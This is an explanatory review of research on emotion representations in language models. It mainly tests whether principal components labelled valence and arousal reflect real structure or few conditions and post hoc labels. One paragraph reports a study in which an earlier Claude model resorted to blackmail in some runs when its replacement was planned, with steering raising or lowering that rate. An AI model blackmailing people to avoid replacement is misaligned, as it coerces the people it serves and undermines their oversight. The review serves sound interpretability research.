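# Are the valence and arousal axes found in language models real or small-sample artifacts?

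## Emotion vectors, principal components and the valence–arousal plane

Language models such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemma turn text into long lists of numbers, and several research groups have studied how those numbers represent emotions. They use similar methods. Researchers give a model many texts about emotions such as anger, joy and boredom, record its internal numbers, average them for each emotion, and find the directions along which the averages differ most. In 2025 and 2026, a number of groups reported similar results, with the averages differing mainly along one axis from unpleasant to pleasant (valence) and another from calm to excited (arousal). The match is interesting because psychologists have long used the same two axes to describe human feeling. But there is reason to suspect the results, because some studies use 171 emotions while others use only six or seven,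 and the statistical method produces axes from any data.

### From text to emotion vector

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model represents every token as a list of p numbers. This list, or its average over a whole text, is called an activation. Gemma 2 27B, an open model with 46 layers, has p = 4,608, so each of its activations is a point in a space of 4,608 dimensions. Texts that the model processes in similar ways give nearby points.

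The study that most later work refers to is by a team at Anthropic. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write one-paragraph stories in which a character feels a given emotion. They used 171 emotion words, 100 topics and 12 stories per topic, which makes 1,200 stories for each emotion. They then recorded the same model's activations on the stories, averaging over the tokens of each story from the 50th onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent. To get the emotion vector for, say, "afraid", they averaged over all the "afraid" stories and subtracted the average over all 171 emotions:

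$$v_{\text{afraid}} = \bar{h}_{\text{afraid}} - \bar{h}_{\text{all emotions}}$$

Much of an activation reflects things unrelated to emotion, such as the text being in English, being a story and having characters. All 171 averages share these things, so the subtraction cancels them. The team then found the directions along which activations vary most on emotionally neutral transcripts and removed those directions from the emotion vectors. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated the procedure on Gemma 2 27B with newly generated stories, and this second step removed 18% of the variance.

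Other groups build their vectors differently. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, took the activation at the last token of each text and subtracted the average over neutral texts. Usman (2026), in *Under Pressure*, used messages in eight tones (pressure, shame, curiosity, threat and so on) instead of emotion words. He gave a small open model, Qwen 3.5 0.8B, coding tasks that have no solution, followed by these messages, and subtracted the average activation for the calm tone from the averages for the other seven. In this report, a condition is one emotion word or one type of prompt, represented by its average activation.

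The choice of baseline usually doesn't affect the map, because the analysis that follows begins by subtracting the average row of the table, which removes anything all the rows share, including the baseline. The exception is a study that first rescales each vector to length one, as Usman did. In that case the baseline changes the vectors' directions before the average is subtracted, so it still affects the map.

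### Principal component analysis on four emotions

Stacking the vectors for n conditions gives a table with n rows and p columns. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the rows vary most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary most, and so on. These directions are the principal components (PC1, PC2, etc.). A condition's position along a component is its score, and the fraction of the total variance along a component is its variance share.

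Four invented emotions in three dimensions are enough to show the arithmetic. The average row of the raw table is (5, 5, 3).

| Emotion | Raw average | Centred | PC1 score | PC2 score | PC3 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| excited | (9, 7, 5) | (4, 2, 2) | 4.24 | 2 | 1.41 |
| calm | (7, 9, 1) | (2, 4, −2) | 4.24 | −2 | −1.41 |
| angry | (1, 3, 5) | (−4, −2, 2) | −4.24 | 2 | −1.41 |
| sad | (3, 1, 1) | (−2, −4, −2) | −4.24 | −2 | 1.41 |

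The first two dimensions mostly rise and fall together, so PC1 weights them equally and gives the third no weight. The PC1 score of "excited" is (4 + 2)/√2 = 4.24. The squares of the four PC1 scores add up to 72 and the squares of all the centred entries add up to 96, so PC1 accounts for 72/96, or 75%, of the variance, the largest share of any direction. PC2 is the third dimension, with a sum of squares of 16 and a 17% share, and PC3 is the difference between the first two dimensions, with a sum of squares of 8 and an 8% share.

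Valence and arousal are post hoc labels for PC1 and PC2, meaning that they are chosen after seeing how the emotions score on each axis. Most people would choose these names from the scores in the table, but PC2, which separates excited and angry from calm and sad, could just as well reflect how much shouting the texts contain. Post hoc labels are easy to find when there are few conditions. Four emotions can be split into two pairs in only three ways, and two of those splits match valence and arousal.

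The signs of the scores are also arbitrary, because multiplying a whole column of scores by −1 leaves the analysis equally correct. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in a standard review, *Principal component analysis*, describe the main uses of the method as descriptive rather than inferential. It summarises the table in hand and does not by itself show whether another table would give the same axes.

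The number of conditions also limits the number of components. Centred rows add up to zero, so the last row equals minus the sum of the others, and n conditions span at most n − 1 directions, however large p is. *Principal component analysis*, a course note from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, demonstrates this with a table of random numbers with 10 rows and 100 columns, which has 10 independent directions before centring and 9 after. When there are few conditions, a few components must therefore explain all the variance, and with two conditions a single component explains 100%.

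In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for six emotions from models that process both images and text. In each of their sets, five components account for all the variance, and the first two account for 55% to 75%. This is weaker evidence of a two-dimensional structure than it sounds because, as they note, two of five equal components would already account for 40%. For Usman's seven conditions, the same benchmark is 33%, and the observed figure is 76%. The benchmark falls to just under 8% for 27 conditions and about 1% for 171. Even these benchmarks are too lenient, because pure noise also spreads unevenly over the components, which gives the first two more than an equal share.

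### Valence, arousal and human ratings

Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is. Arousal is how activated or calm it is, not how strong it is, so grief can be intense but low in arousal. The psychologist James Russell proposed the circumplex model in 1980, and others have since disputed it. It places emotions in a circle on the plane of these two axes, with excitement at the upper right, serenity at the lower right, gloom at the lower left and fear at the upper left. Researchers compare a language model's components with human judgement using affect norms, which are published average ratings of words. One common set, published by Russell and Albert Mehrabian in 1977, contains ratings of 151 emotion terms by 300 people. Another, the NRC-VAD lexicon, contains crowdsourced ratings of 44,728 English words. Both also rate dominance, the sense of being in control, which separates anger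 from fear when valence and arousal barely do.

The comparison is usually a correlation, r, which is 1 when scores and ratings rise together in a perfect straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. Sofroniew and colleagues used 171 emotions, 45 of which appear in the 1977 norms. Over those 45, they found r = 0.81 between PC1 and rated pleasure, and r = 0.66 between PC2 and rated arousal.

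### Null distributions and permutation tests

To judge an r of 0.66, we need to know what values r would take if PC2 were unrelated to arousal. A statistic's null distribution consists of the values it would take if the claimed structure were absent. A permutation test builds this distribution from the data by shuffling the labels many times and recomputing the statistic after each shuffle.

If people rate the pleasantness of the same four emotions on a scale from 1 to 9, and give excited 8, calm 7, angry 2 and sad 1, the ratings have a correlation of 0.99 with the PC1 scores. There are 24 ways to assign these four ratings to the four emotions. In 4 of them, including the original, excited and calm get the two high ratings and the correlation is 0.99. In another 4, angry and sad get the two high ratings and the correlation is −0.99. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so a researcher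 would have flipped it and reported 0.99 in those cases too. The p-value is the share of the null distribution at least as extreme as the observed result, which here is 8 out of 24, or one third, so even a correlation of 0.99 over these four emotions is not good evidence that PC1 represents valence.

The same test has more statistical power with more conditions. Hollowell shuffled the ratings of the 45 shared emotions 5,000 times. The actual correlations on Gemma were 0.72 for valence and 0.67 for arousal, and no shuffle produced a correlation as high as either, so p is about 0.0002, roughly the smallest value that 5,000 shuffles can give.

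A permutation test accounts only for chance in what it shuffles. Hollowell's test keeps the word list, stories, layer and choice of component fixed. If a researcher had searched ten components and reported the one that best matched arousal, a valid test would have to repeat that search after every shuffle.

### More texts or more emotions

In this literature, "sample size" can mean either the number of texts averaged for each condition (m) or the number of conditions (n). Confusing the two makes weak evidence look strong.

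Raising m makes each vector more precise but does not add rows to the table. The noise in an average of independent texts shrinks with the square root of m, so going from Usman's 20 runs per condition to the 1,200 stories of the Anthropic study cuts it by a factor of nearly eight. Similarly, weighing seven people a thousand times each gives a precise weight for each of them but little information about what people in general weigh.

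The map by Sun and colleagues draws on a dataset of 211,225 labelled texts, but it has only 27 emotions, and the number of emotions is the sample size that matters for any claim about how emotions are arranged. Usman calls his map exploratory, lists the 20 samples per condition among its limitations, and suggests that larger samples would "stabilize the PCA geometry". Larger samples would steady the positions of his seven points, but the axes would still be based on only seven ways to phrase a follow-up message.

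Hollowell refitted the components on random subsets of 27 emotions. He kept all 1,200 stories per emotion, so the individual vectors were as precise as before and only the number of emotions, n, changed. Arousal moved off PC2 in two out of three subsets, and the median correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.43.

Even n can overstate the evidence, because emotion words include near-synonyms. On Gemma, the vectors for "afraid" and "scared" have a cosine similarity of 0.987, where 1 means that they point the same way. A list of 171 words therefore holds fewer than 171 independent cases, though surely many more than seven. A large p doesn't help, because extra columns only describe the same rows in more detail.

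### What "real" could mean, and of what

Calling an axis real can mean at least three things. First, it may mean that the axis is more than sampling noise, so that new texts about the same emotions would produce it again and it matches human ratings better than shuffled ones. Second, it may mean that the axis is not an artifact of the analysis, created by the choice of baseline, layer or cleaning step, or by naming the axis after finding it. Third, it may mean that the axis holds for emotions, texts and models that were not used to find it, which only a held-out test can show.

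Arousal on Gemma easily passes the permutation test and holds up without the cleaning step, at r = 0.62. But it is consistently on PC2 only from layer 27 onward, and it tends to disappear when the list is cut to 27 emotions. Hollowell counted valence as replicated, but not arousal.

That verdict is a reason to split the question by claim as well. The first claim is that valence, or pleasantness, is the main way in which a model's emotion vectors differ. The second is that arousal, or activation, forms a separate second axis. The third is that emotions form a ring in the order the circumplex predicts, rather than a filled cloud or an arc. The fourth is that two dimensions suffice, meaning that little of importance lies outside the plane. None of these claims guarantees the next. On Gemma, the first two principal components together explain 40% of the variance, and PC3 explains 11.6%, not far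 below PC2's 13.4%. A model could have both valence and arousal axes and still need many more dimensions to represent its emotions.

There are three views of these maps. The first is that models do organise emotions by valence and arousal, as Sofroniew and colleagues and Sun and colleagues report. Sceptics argue that almost any data can yield such a map if there are few conditions and a label is added afterwards. Usman's study is open to this criticism because it has seven conditions and a positive–negative split drawn by hand afterwards. A third view is that the structure exists but comes from the input words and stories, in which case much of it should appear in a model's fixed word vectors, before any layer has processed context. Sofroniew and colleagues raised this possibility themselves, writing that a simple embeddings model applied to their stories, or even to the bare emotion words,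 might uncover something similar.

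## The case that models organise emotions by valence and arousal

A language model learns to predict the next token of text that people wrote, and what people write depends partly on how they feel. Sofroniew and colleagues give the example of a customer who words a reply differently when frustrated than when satisfied. Keeping track of a character's emotions should therefore help a model predict what the character says next. If human emotions differ mainly in valence and arousal, a model trained on enough human writing would probably represent them that way too.

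Sun and colleagues go further by borrowing Russell's idea of core affect, in which people feel a continuous mixture of valence and arousal and name it as anger or joy once they attribute it to a cause. For a model, this would mean that the vectors for named emotions are mixtures of two more basic directions. The group presents this as a modelling choice and does not claim that models feel anything. Besides studying geometry, both groups change a model's activations and observe its output.

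### The map of 171 emotions

The Anthropic map is based on stories that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about 171 emotions. The instructions for writing the stories forbade the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the "afraid" vector does not just reflect the word "afraid" appearing in the stories about fear. A story had to convey fear through what the character did, said, thought and physically felt. The team read ten random stories for each of thirty emotions to check that the intended emotion came across.

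The cleaning step removes the directions that account for half the variance on neutral dialogues. It matters less, because the team reports that their qualitative findings hold without it.

At a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, PC1 explains 26% of the variance among the 171 vectors and PC2 explains 15%, both far above the roughly 0.6% each component would explain if the variance were spread evenly. PC1 runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism, and its correlation with human valence ratings is 0.81. PC2 runs from serene and reflective states to angry and playful ones, and its correlation with human arousal ratings is 0.66.

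The match is looser for arousal in two other ways. Depending on the layer, arousal occupies a mix of PC2 and PC3, so it doesn't have its own component throughout the model. Sofroniew and colleagues also describe it as the intensity of an emotion, which is a different property from arousal. PC1 and PC2 together leave 59% of the variance unexplained.

The study's best evidence that the arrangement is stable comes from dialogues. The team generated conversations between two speakers with different emotions, and extracted one set of 171 vectors for the speaker's emotion and another for the other party's. The two vectors for the same emotion were nearly perpendicular, so the model represents the speaker's anger and the other party's anger along different directions. But the pattern of similarities among the 171 emotions was much the same in both sets, and it was similar across layers from the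 early-middle ones onward. Noise in one collection of stories is unlikely to produce this agreement, but the emotion words themselves could more easily do so, because they are the same in both sets.

The vectors also respond to meaning, not only to emotional vocabulary. In one test, a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for help getting more. Raising the dose from 1,000 mg to a life-threatening 8,000 mg changes only one digit of the prompt but increases the activation of the "terrified" vector in the later layers. This is evidence that individual emotion vectors track something real, but it doesn't bear on whether valence and arousal are the right axes for describing them.

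The team says it does not find the geometry "particularly surprising" and treats it as a sanity check that the vectors capture meaningful emotional structure. It puts more emphasis on its finding that the vectors influence what the model does.

### Steering the model's stated preferences

Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations while it runs and seeing how its output changes. It helps test whether the model uses its representation of an emotion, which correlations alone cannot establish.

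Sofroniew and colleagues first measured the model's preferences without steering. They wrote 64 activities, ranging from "be trusted with something important to someone" to defrauding elderly people, and asked the model to choose between the two activities in each of the 4,032 ordered pairs. From these choices they computed an Elo score for each activity, which rises when the model picks that activity and falls when it picks the other. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and defrauding elderly people scored 583.

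They then asked the model about each activity separately and measured how active each emotion vector was on the words describing it. The Elo scores correlated with activation of the "blissful" vector at 0.71 and the "hostile" vector at −0.74.

To test whether emotion vectors could change the model's preferences, they split the activities into two halves, added a vector on the words describing one half, and repeated all the comparisons, doing this for each of 35 vectors. Adding "blissful" raised the steered activities by 212 Elo points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been preferred half the time would be preferred 77% of the time after a 212-point gain and 15% of the time after a 303-point loss. Each vector's steering effect correlated at 0.85 with its original correlation with preference, so the emotions that went along with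 the model's preferences were mostly also the ones that could change them.

This is good evidence that the vectors matter. The correlation of 0.85 is probably somewhat high for a typical emotion, because the team chose the 35 vectors to cover the range from strongly negative to strongly positive correlations, and a wide spread of cases raises a correlation. It's less clear that the result is about valence. "Blissful" and "hostile" differ in friendliness as well as pleasantness, and several of the activities involve harming someone, so an axis running from kindness to malice might predict the same choices.

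The direct test would be to steer along PC1 and PC2 and see whether preferences shift with PC1 but not with PC2. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, a philosophical review of the evidence for pleasant and unpleasant states in language models, points out that the team steered only along the vectors of specific emotions, never along PC1. He adds that a direction could affect choices like this without being a pleasant or unpleasant state of the model. It could represent a preference, a judgement that something is valuable, or a character's feelings. Any of these would be enough for the geometric claim, but the axis labelled "valence" would represent something different in each case.

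Another experiment in the Anthropic study suggests that an emotion's position on the plane is a poor guide to behaviour. The team tested how often an earlier version of the model resorted to blackmail when a company planned to replace it. Without steering, it did so in 22% of runs. Steering towards "desperate" raised this to 72%, and steering towards "calm" lowered it to zero. The plane can account for these results, since the two emotions lie on opposite sides of both axes. But steering towards "happy" and steering towards "sad" both lowered the rate, and the team concluded that valence alone does not drive the behaviour. Even both axes together do not explain the result for "nervous", which is unpleasant and activated, like "desperate". Steering away from it made blackmail more frequent, and in those runs the model's reasoning was confident and showed few moral reservations. Nervousness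 seems to differ from desperation here in something like caution, which neither axis represents.

### An axis derived from rewards

A different group, Han and colleagues (2026), found something like valence without using any emotion words. In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, they used reinforcement learning, which rewards some outcomes and penalises others, to train several language models to move through a maze described in text. According to Williams, each tile of the maze was one of three emoji chosen for having no pleasant or unpleasant associations. One emoji earned a reward, another a penalty, and the third a very small deduction per step. After training, the researchers averaged the model's activations over the paths that ended on a penalty tile and subtracted the average over all other paths. They did the same for the reward tile.

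The reward and penalty vectors were nearly opposite. Some opposition is unavoidable with only three kinds of tile. If the three averages were equally far apart and had equal weight, the two vectors would have a cosine similarity of −0.5. The vectors were much closer to opposite than that, so a single axis from penalty to reward is a fair description.

Outside the maze, steering towards the penalty end of the same axis made the models write more negatively, report less confidence in their answers and backtrack more often. Activation along the axis also tracked whether a model had answered factual questions correctly. These results held in models that had not been trained on the maze, so Han and colleagues argue that the training used an axis the models already had. They call it an axis of functional welfare, meaning that it reflects how well or badly the model is doing at its goals.

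The valence claim depends on how the reward axis relates to the emotion vectors. The reward vector falls on the pleasant side of the emotion vectors' PC1 and the penalty vector on the unpleasant side. Vectors extracted before maze training don't show this pattern. However, Williams gives the cosine similarity between the reward axis and PC1 as only 0.12, so about 1.4% (0.12²) of the reward axis's squared length lies along PC1. Two random directions in a space of about 2,500 dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.02, so the overlap is probably not chance, although activations don't fill the space evenly and a fair benchmark would be higher. The two axes are related but far from identical. The model may have one direction for "this is going well" and another for "this character feels good", which overlap slightly because the two so often go together in human writing.

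The maze experiment offers no support for an arousal axis, because it compares success with failure and has no conditions that differ in arousal but are equally good or bad.

### Steering the tone of generated text

The most direct causal evidence for arousal comes from Sun and colleagues. They fitted a valence axis and an arousal axis, each a combination of several principal components, to the model's own ratings of 27 emotion words. They then steered the model along these axes to test whether this changed the emotional tone of its writing.

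They gave Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, 130 prompts written to avoid emotional language, such as "Describe someone opening a letter." While the model answered, they added a steering vector at every layer and token. They tested 12 directions in the valence-arousal plane, 30 degrees apart, at 45 strengths from 0.01 to 0.45. An automatic scorer called VAD-BERT then rated the answers for valence and arousal on scales from 1 to 5. Without steering, the average answer scored 3.05 for valence and 3.29 for arousal, so both scores had room to rise or fall. At full strength, the scores changed as follows.

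| Direction of the push | Change in valence | Change in arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Towards pleasant | +0.75 | +0.49 |
| Towards unpleasant | −0.73 | +0.22 |
| Towards high arousal | negligible | +0.50 |
| Towards low arousal | negligible | −0.16 |

This is a stricter test than a correlation with word ratings. The axes were fitted without the prompts, the generated answers or the scorer, so the procedure did not guarantee that the scores would move in the expected direction. For valence, pushes in opposite directions along the axis have almost exactly opposite effects, and a second scorer, which rates sentiment from a list of words, shows the same pattern.

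The arousal column is messier, because pushing towards either pleasantness or unpleasantness also raised arousal. The push towards pleasantness raised it by 0.49, about as much as pushing along the arousal axis did. Sun and colleagues explain this by people's known tendency to rate strongly pleasant and strongly unpleasant words as more arousing than neutral ones.

Splitting the effects of each pair of opposite pushes into two parts shows what the arousal axis contributes. Half the difference between the effects is the part that depends on direction, and half the sum is the part that a push in either direction produces. For the effect of the arousal axis on arousal, the directional part is (0.50 + 0.16)/2 = 0.33 and the common part is 0.17. For the effect of the valence axis on arousal, the directional part is only about 0.14 and the common part is 0.36. So the arousal axis has its own effect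 on arousal, without changing valence. Its directional effect is a little under half that of the valence axis on valence, which is 0.74.

These numbers also need caution because they come from the strongest steering, and steering too hard makes a model produce text unlike anything it would normally write. In separate tests on the same model, Sun and colleagues found that less than 2% of outputs were abnormal in this way at strengths up to 0.20. At 0.45, the share was 29–71% for arousal steering and 84–94% for steering towards unpleasantness. If anything similar happened with the 130 prompts, the −0.73 in the table comes largely from degraded text, and an automatic scorer's rating of the emotional tone of such text is weak evidence. Results at a strength of 0.20 would be more convincing, even if the changes were smaller. No people rated the answers, and the team acknowledges that human ratings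 would be stronger evidence.

### The puzzle of the random directions

Sun and colleagues also found that steering along the two axes changes how often their models decline requests, an effect that Han and colleagues also report for their reward axis. Steering also changes sycophancy, which here means siding with an opinion the user has stated. On one set of political questions, Llama sided with the user 78% of the time. Steering by 0.30 towards low arousal lowered this to 61%, and steering by the same amount towards unpleasantness lowered it to 47%.

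As controls, they steered along nine random directions: three inside the valence–arousal plane, three perpendicular to it, and three unrestricted. They report that all nine had similarly flat effects.

Flat effects are expected for directions outside the plane but very hard to explain for directions inside it. Any direction in the plane is a mixture of the two axes, so steering along it steers along both at once. For example, a push of 0.30 along the direction halfway between unpleasant and low arousal equals a push of about 0.21 along each axis. At 0.20, valence steering alone lowered agreement by 16 points and arousal steering alone lowered it by 4, so the halfway direction should lower it by roughly 20.

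A direction in the plane can be flat only if its two contributions cancel. If the effects add up and grow in proportion to the push, the drops of 31 and 17 points at a strength of 0.30 imply that a random direction in the plane has about a 5% chance of staying within three points of the baseline. For three independent directions, the chance that all do so is about one in 6,000. The effects are only roughly proportional. On another set of questions, for example, pushes towards pleasant and towards unpleasant both lowered agreement. But no plausible departure from proportionality would make flat results likely.

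The way the controls worked probably explains this. The steering acts at every layer, and each layer has its own fitted plane. If the procedure drew a new random angle at each layer, the pushes would point to different emotions at different layers and mostly cancel out, whereas the fitted axes push the same way throughout. Averaging over the three draws could also hide effects that go in opposite directions. Or the random pushes may have been smaller than those along the fitted axes.

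Whatever the explanation, a flat result inside the plane shouldn't count in favour of the axes. If the plane is real, the effect of a direction inside it should follow from its angle, so each such direction tests that prediction. The experiment on text comes closer to such a test, because its 12 directions cover the whole plane and the scores vary with the angle. But it lacks a comparison with directions outside the plane, because the team describes the nine random controls only for the tests of behaviour.

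The two axes' advantage over ordinary emotion vectors is also weaker than Sun and colleagues report. They write that the axes outperform the individual emotions on sycophancy, where the strongest emotion vector lowers agreement by 11 points. But their results table includes an emotion vector that lowers it by 21 points, to 57%, which is better than the arousal axis (61%) though not as good as the valence axis.

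### Removing the emotion directions

Steering adds something to a model that may not normally be there. The complementary experiment is to take the emotion directions away and see what the model can no longer do. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, ran this experiment on two small models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion and with 3 billion parameters. They computed vectors for four pleasant emotions (joy, love, excitement and gratitude) and four unpleasant ones (sadness, anger, fear and disgust) from labelled texts. Because each vector is a contrast with the other seven emotions, the eight add up to zero and span at most seven dimensions. The researchers removed this seven-dimensional subspace from the activations while the models judged whether tweets were positive or negative:

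$$h' = h - \beta\, Q Q^{\top} h$$

Here h is the original activation, the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the emotion subspace, and β is the fraction to remove.

With β = 1, removing the emotion subspace lowered accuracy by more than nine percentage points in both models, while removing seven random dimensions lowered it by less than one point. This comparison isn't fair, because activations extend much further along the emotion directions than along random ones. In the smaller model, removing the emotion subspace took away 4.7% of the activations' squared length, against 0.8% for a random subspace. In the larger model, the figures were 8.1% and 0.35%. The researchers therefore reduced β for each text until both removals changed the activations by the same amount, and repeated the comparison with 50 random subspaces.

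| Loss of accuracy, in percentage points | 0.5B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| Full removal of emotion directions, tweets | 9.33 | 9.67 |
| Full removal of random directions, tweets | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Excess loss at equal size, tweets | 2.39 | 1.10 |
| Excess loss at equal size, film reviews | 0.66 | 0.57 |

The excess loss is the amount by which removing emotion directions hurts more than removing random ones. On tweets, it remains statistically significant in both models after correcting for eight comparisons, though a stricter method gives an interval that includes zero for the larger model. On film reviews, it is not significant in either model after the same correction. Khan and colleagues call both analyses exploratory, partly because they had looked at the 600 tweets before making the final comparison.

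The excess loss of one or two points in the third row is small but not negligible, because the change that caused it was mild. The size of the change grows with the square of β, so equal size requires a β of about 0.4 in the smaller model and 0.2 in the larger, which shrank the emotion components by only two-fifths and one-fifth. The third row does show that most of the gap between nine points and one came from the size of the change and not from its direction.

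To measure how much the emotion subspace overlaps with plain sentiment, the researchers computed a sentiment direction from the difference between positive and negative tweets. The emotion subspace contains 57–59% of that direction's squared length, compared with about 1% for a random subspace of the same size. The loss of accuracy may therefore come from removing a general positive–negative direction rather than anything specific to emotion. This hardly weakens the valence claim, because such a direction is close to what valence means, but it does suggest that the emotion vectors are one of several ways to find it. The experiment provides no information about arousal, because the task was to tell positive from negative.

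The result of a steering experiment in the same study depended on whether the emotion vectors were cleaned first. Khan and colleagues made a valence direction by subtracting the average of the four unpleasant emotions from the average of the four pleasant ones. They steered the model with it and measured the shift in the model's relative preference for the answer "positive". In every setting they tried, the raw direction had a smaller effect than the strongest of 50 random directions. They then cleaned the emotion vectors with the Anthropic study's method, which removes the components that account for half of the variance on neutral text. The cleaned valence direction had a larger effect than all 50 random directions in every setting. In the smaller model, its cosine similarity with the sentiment direction on tweets rose from 0.08 to 0.72.

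In these two models, a single component carries over 99% of the variance on neutral text, and removing it uncovers the valence direction. The removal uses no information about which emotions are pleasant, so it doesn't make the direction an artifact. But while the Anthropic team could skip this step on Claude and reach the same qualitative conclusions, a researcher who skipped it on Qwen2.5 would have concluded that steering along the valence direction works no better than steering along a lucky random one.

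### What steering can establish

Simple geometry limits how far experiments of this kind can support the two axes. Suppose that an outcome, such as the valence score of a text, changes in proportion to the push. There is then one direction, g, along which the outcome changes fastest, and a push of strength α along a unit direction u changes the outcome by

$$\alpha\, g \cdot u = \alpha\, \lVert g \rVert \cos\theta$$

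where θ is the angle between u and g. Every direction has some effect unless it is exactly perpendicular to g, and a direction 45 degrees away from g still has 71% of the maximum effect. A strong effect shows that a direction matters for the outcome. It doesn't show that the direction is the one the model uses, or that it is better than its neighbours.

The same formula explains why random directions are an easy benchmark. In a space with thousands of dimensions, nearly all directions are almost perpendicular to g, so they have almost no effect. Beating them shows that a direction isn't arbitrary. A harder and more informative benchmark would use other directions taken from real text, such as formality, politeness or the difference between two topics. Khan and colleagues recommend controls of this kind for future work, and acknowledge that their own results hold only against random subspaces.

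The separate effects of the two axes in the text experiment, where arousal steering left valence unchanged, do not settle whether models organise emotions by valence and arousal, because the separation depends on the choice of scales. Whenever two outcomes respond differently to steering within a plane, one direction in that plane changes only the first outcome and another changes only the second. Sun and colleagues fitted their axes to ratings of valence and arousal, and scored their texts for the same two qualities. If they had used scales for cheerful energy and tense distress throughout, they could have found two other directions in the same plane that looked just as separate.

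To show that valence and arousal are the natural coordinates, and not just one possible pair, researchers need evidence that doesn't start from ratings of them. Principal component analysis can provide it, because it finds the directions in which the emotion vectors vary most without using ratings. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the results support valence, which lines up with the first component and so explains much more of the variance than the second. The support for arousal is weaker, because it lines up with the second component in some layers and the third in others.

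## The case that few conditions and late labels produce the axes

Principal component analysis doesn't need ratings, but a researcher still has to name the components, and with few enough conditions some name will nearly always fit. The clearest example is *Under Pressure*, Usman's study of prompts in different tones on the small model Qwen 3.5 0.8B. He makes several of the criticisms himself and reports enough detail for readers to work out how surprising his numbers are.

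### Seven framings and a split drawn by hand

All four coding tasks are impossible. One, for example, is to return the sum of an arbitrary list in constant time without loops. The model attempts the task, receives its test results and a message in one of eight tones, and then gives a final answer. Five runs for each combination of task and tone make 160 conversations, or 20 per tone.

Usman built his seven vectors from the activations at the last token of each final answer. Each vector is the difference between one framing and calm, rescaled to length one. At the last of the model's 24 layers, PC1 explains 59.5% of the variance and PC2 16.8%. To interpret PC1, he labeled pressure, threat and shame as negative and curiosity and encouragement as positive by hand, leaving out approval and urgency. The direction from the positive average to the negative average has a cosine of 0.951 with PC1,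 which he takes as a sign of a "valence-like split".

The study describes its map as exploratory and its labels as descriptive, and it notes that calm is a meaningful prompt, not a neutral baseline. It never names PC2, so it makes no claim about arousal or a circular ordering. Its results are evidence about valence and, less directly, about whether two dimensions are enough.

Usman makes one mistake in the map by placing calm at the origin, on the grounds that every vector is a difference from calm. The analysis first subtracts the average of the seven vectors, so the origin is that average and calm belongs somewhere else.

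### Counting the possible splits

Seven framings allow six components, so PC1 would explain 17% of the variance if it were spread equally, and more than that if the data were noise. There are also effectively fewer than seven distinct points, because approval and urgency are nearly identical. Their cosine is 0.957, which puts them 0.29 apart, while curiosity and urgency are 1.58 apart. PCA counts both, so PC1 tilts towards the direction that separates this pair from the rest. If Usman had instead written a second version of the curiosity message, PC1 might have pointed in a different direction.

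A permutation test of the hand-drawn split would reassign the labels at random. Three negative, two positive and two unlabelled framings allow

$$\frac{7!}{3!\,2!\,2!} = 210$$

assignments. Even if the actual split matches PC1 better than all the others, the p-value can't fall below 1/210, or about 0.005. If the test shuffles only the five labelled framings, there are ten assignments and the p-value can't fall below 0.1. In that version no result, however clean, could reach the usual 0.05 threshold.

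Even 1/210 is probably out of reach, because several assignments would match PC1 about equally well. When Usman clustered the seven framings into two groups, curiosity and encouragement formed one group and the remaining five formed the second. If the points form two clumps, PC1 runs from one clump to the other, so any assignment with curiosity and encouragement as the positive pair will match it closely, whichever three of the other five count as negative. There are ten such assignments, and 10/210 is about 0.05.

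These counts also apply only if the group sizes were fixed in advance. Someone labelling the map after seeing it could sort the framings into any two groups and leave out any number of them, which allows 966 splits. There is no sign that Usman searched through these splits, but anyone looking at seven points on a page does a quick version of that search without meaning to.

### Why a random split already lies close to PC1

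The split direction is a mixture of the same seven vectors that determine PC1. It is therefore confined to the six dimensions in which those vectors vary, and within those it favours the directions along which the points spread most. This makes random directions in the full activation space the wrong benchmark for the cosine of 0.951. That space has 1,024 dimensions, according to Qwen, the model's developer, and two random directions in it typically have a cosine of about 0.03.

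The size of this effect follows from a short calculation. Let $x_i$ be the centred vector of framing i, and let d be the split direction before rescaling:

$$d = \tfrac{1}{3}(x_{\text{pressure}} + x_{\text{threat}} + x_{\text{shame}}) - \tfrac{1}{2}(x_{\text{curiosity}} + x_{\text{encouragement}})$$

Shuffling the labels gives each framing a weight of 1/3, −1/2 or 0. Over all 210 assignments, every framing gets each weight equally often, and the weights always add up to zero. The average squared length of d along any component is therefore proportional to the variance that the component carries. With $e_1$ as the direction of PC1 and $\lambda_k$ as the variance along component k,

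$$\frac{\text{average of }(d\cdot e_1)^2}{\text{average of }\lVert d\rVert^2} = \frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_6} = 0.595$$

Random splits therefore have a squared cosine with PC1 of roughly PC1's share of the variance, 0.595, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.77. Averaging the squared cosines of individual splits gives a somewhat lower figure, about 0.45 (a cosine of 0.67), if the random splits are roughly normally distributed. On the same assumption, 6% to 9% of random splits would reach a cosine of 0.951, depending on how the last four components share the remaining variance. This agrees fairly well with the 5% from counting clumps.

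The observed cosine of 0.951 is higher than a typical random split gives, so the labels carry some information about PC1. But the evidence is borderline, and the cosine is not independent of PC1's share of the variance. When PC1 explains 59.5% of the variance, almost any split is likely to have a high cosine with it.

### What else the first component could represent

Even if the split matches PC1 better than chance, the framings labelled positive and negative differ in what the messages ask for and in the kind of answer the model gives, as well as in pleasantness.

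| Framing | Hand label | What the message asks for or stresses | Answers with honesty words (of 20) | Answers passing all visible tests (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
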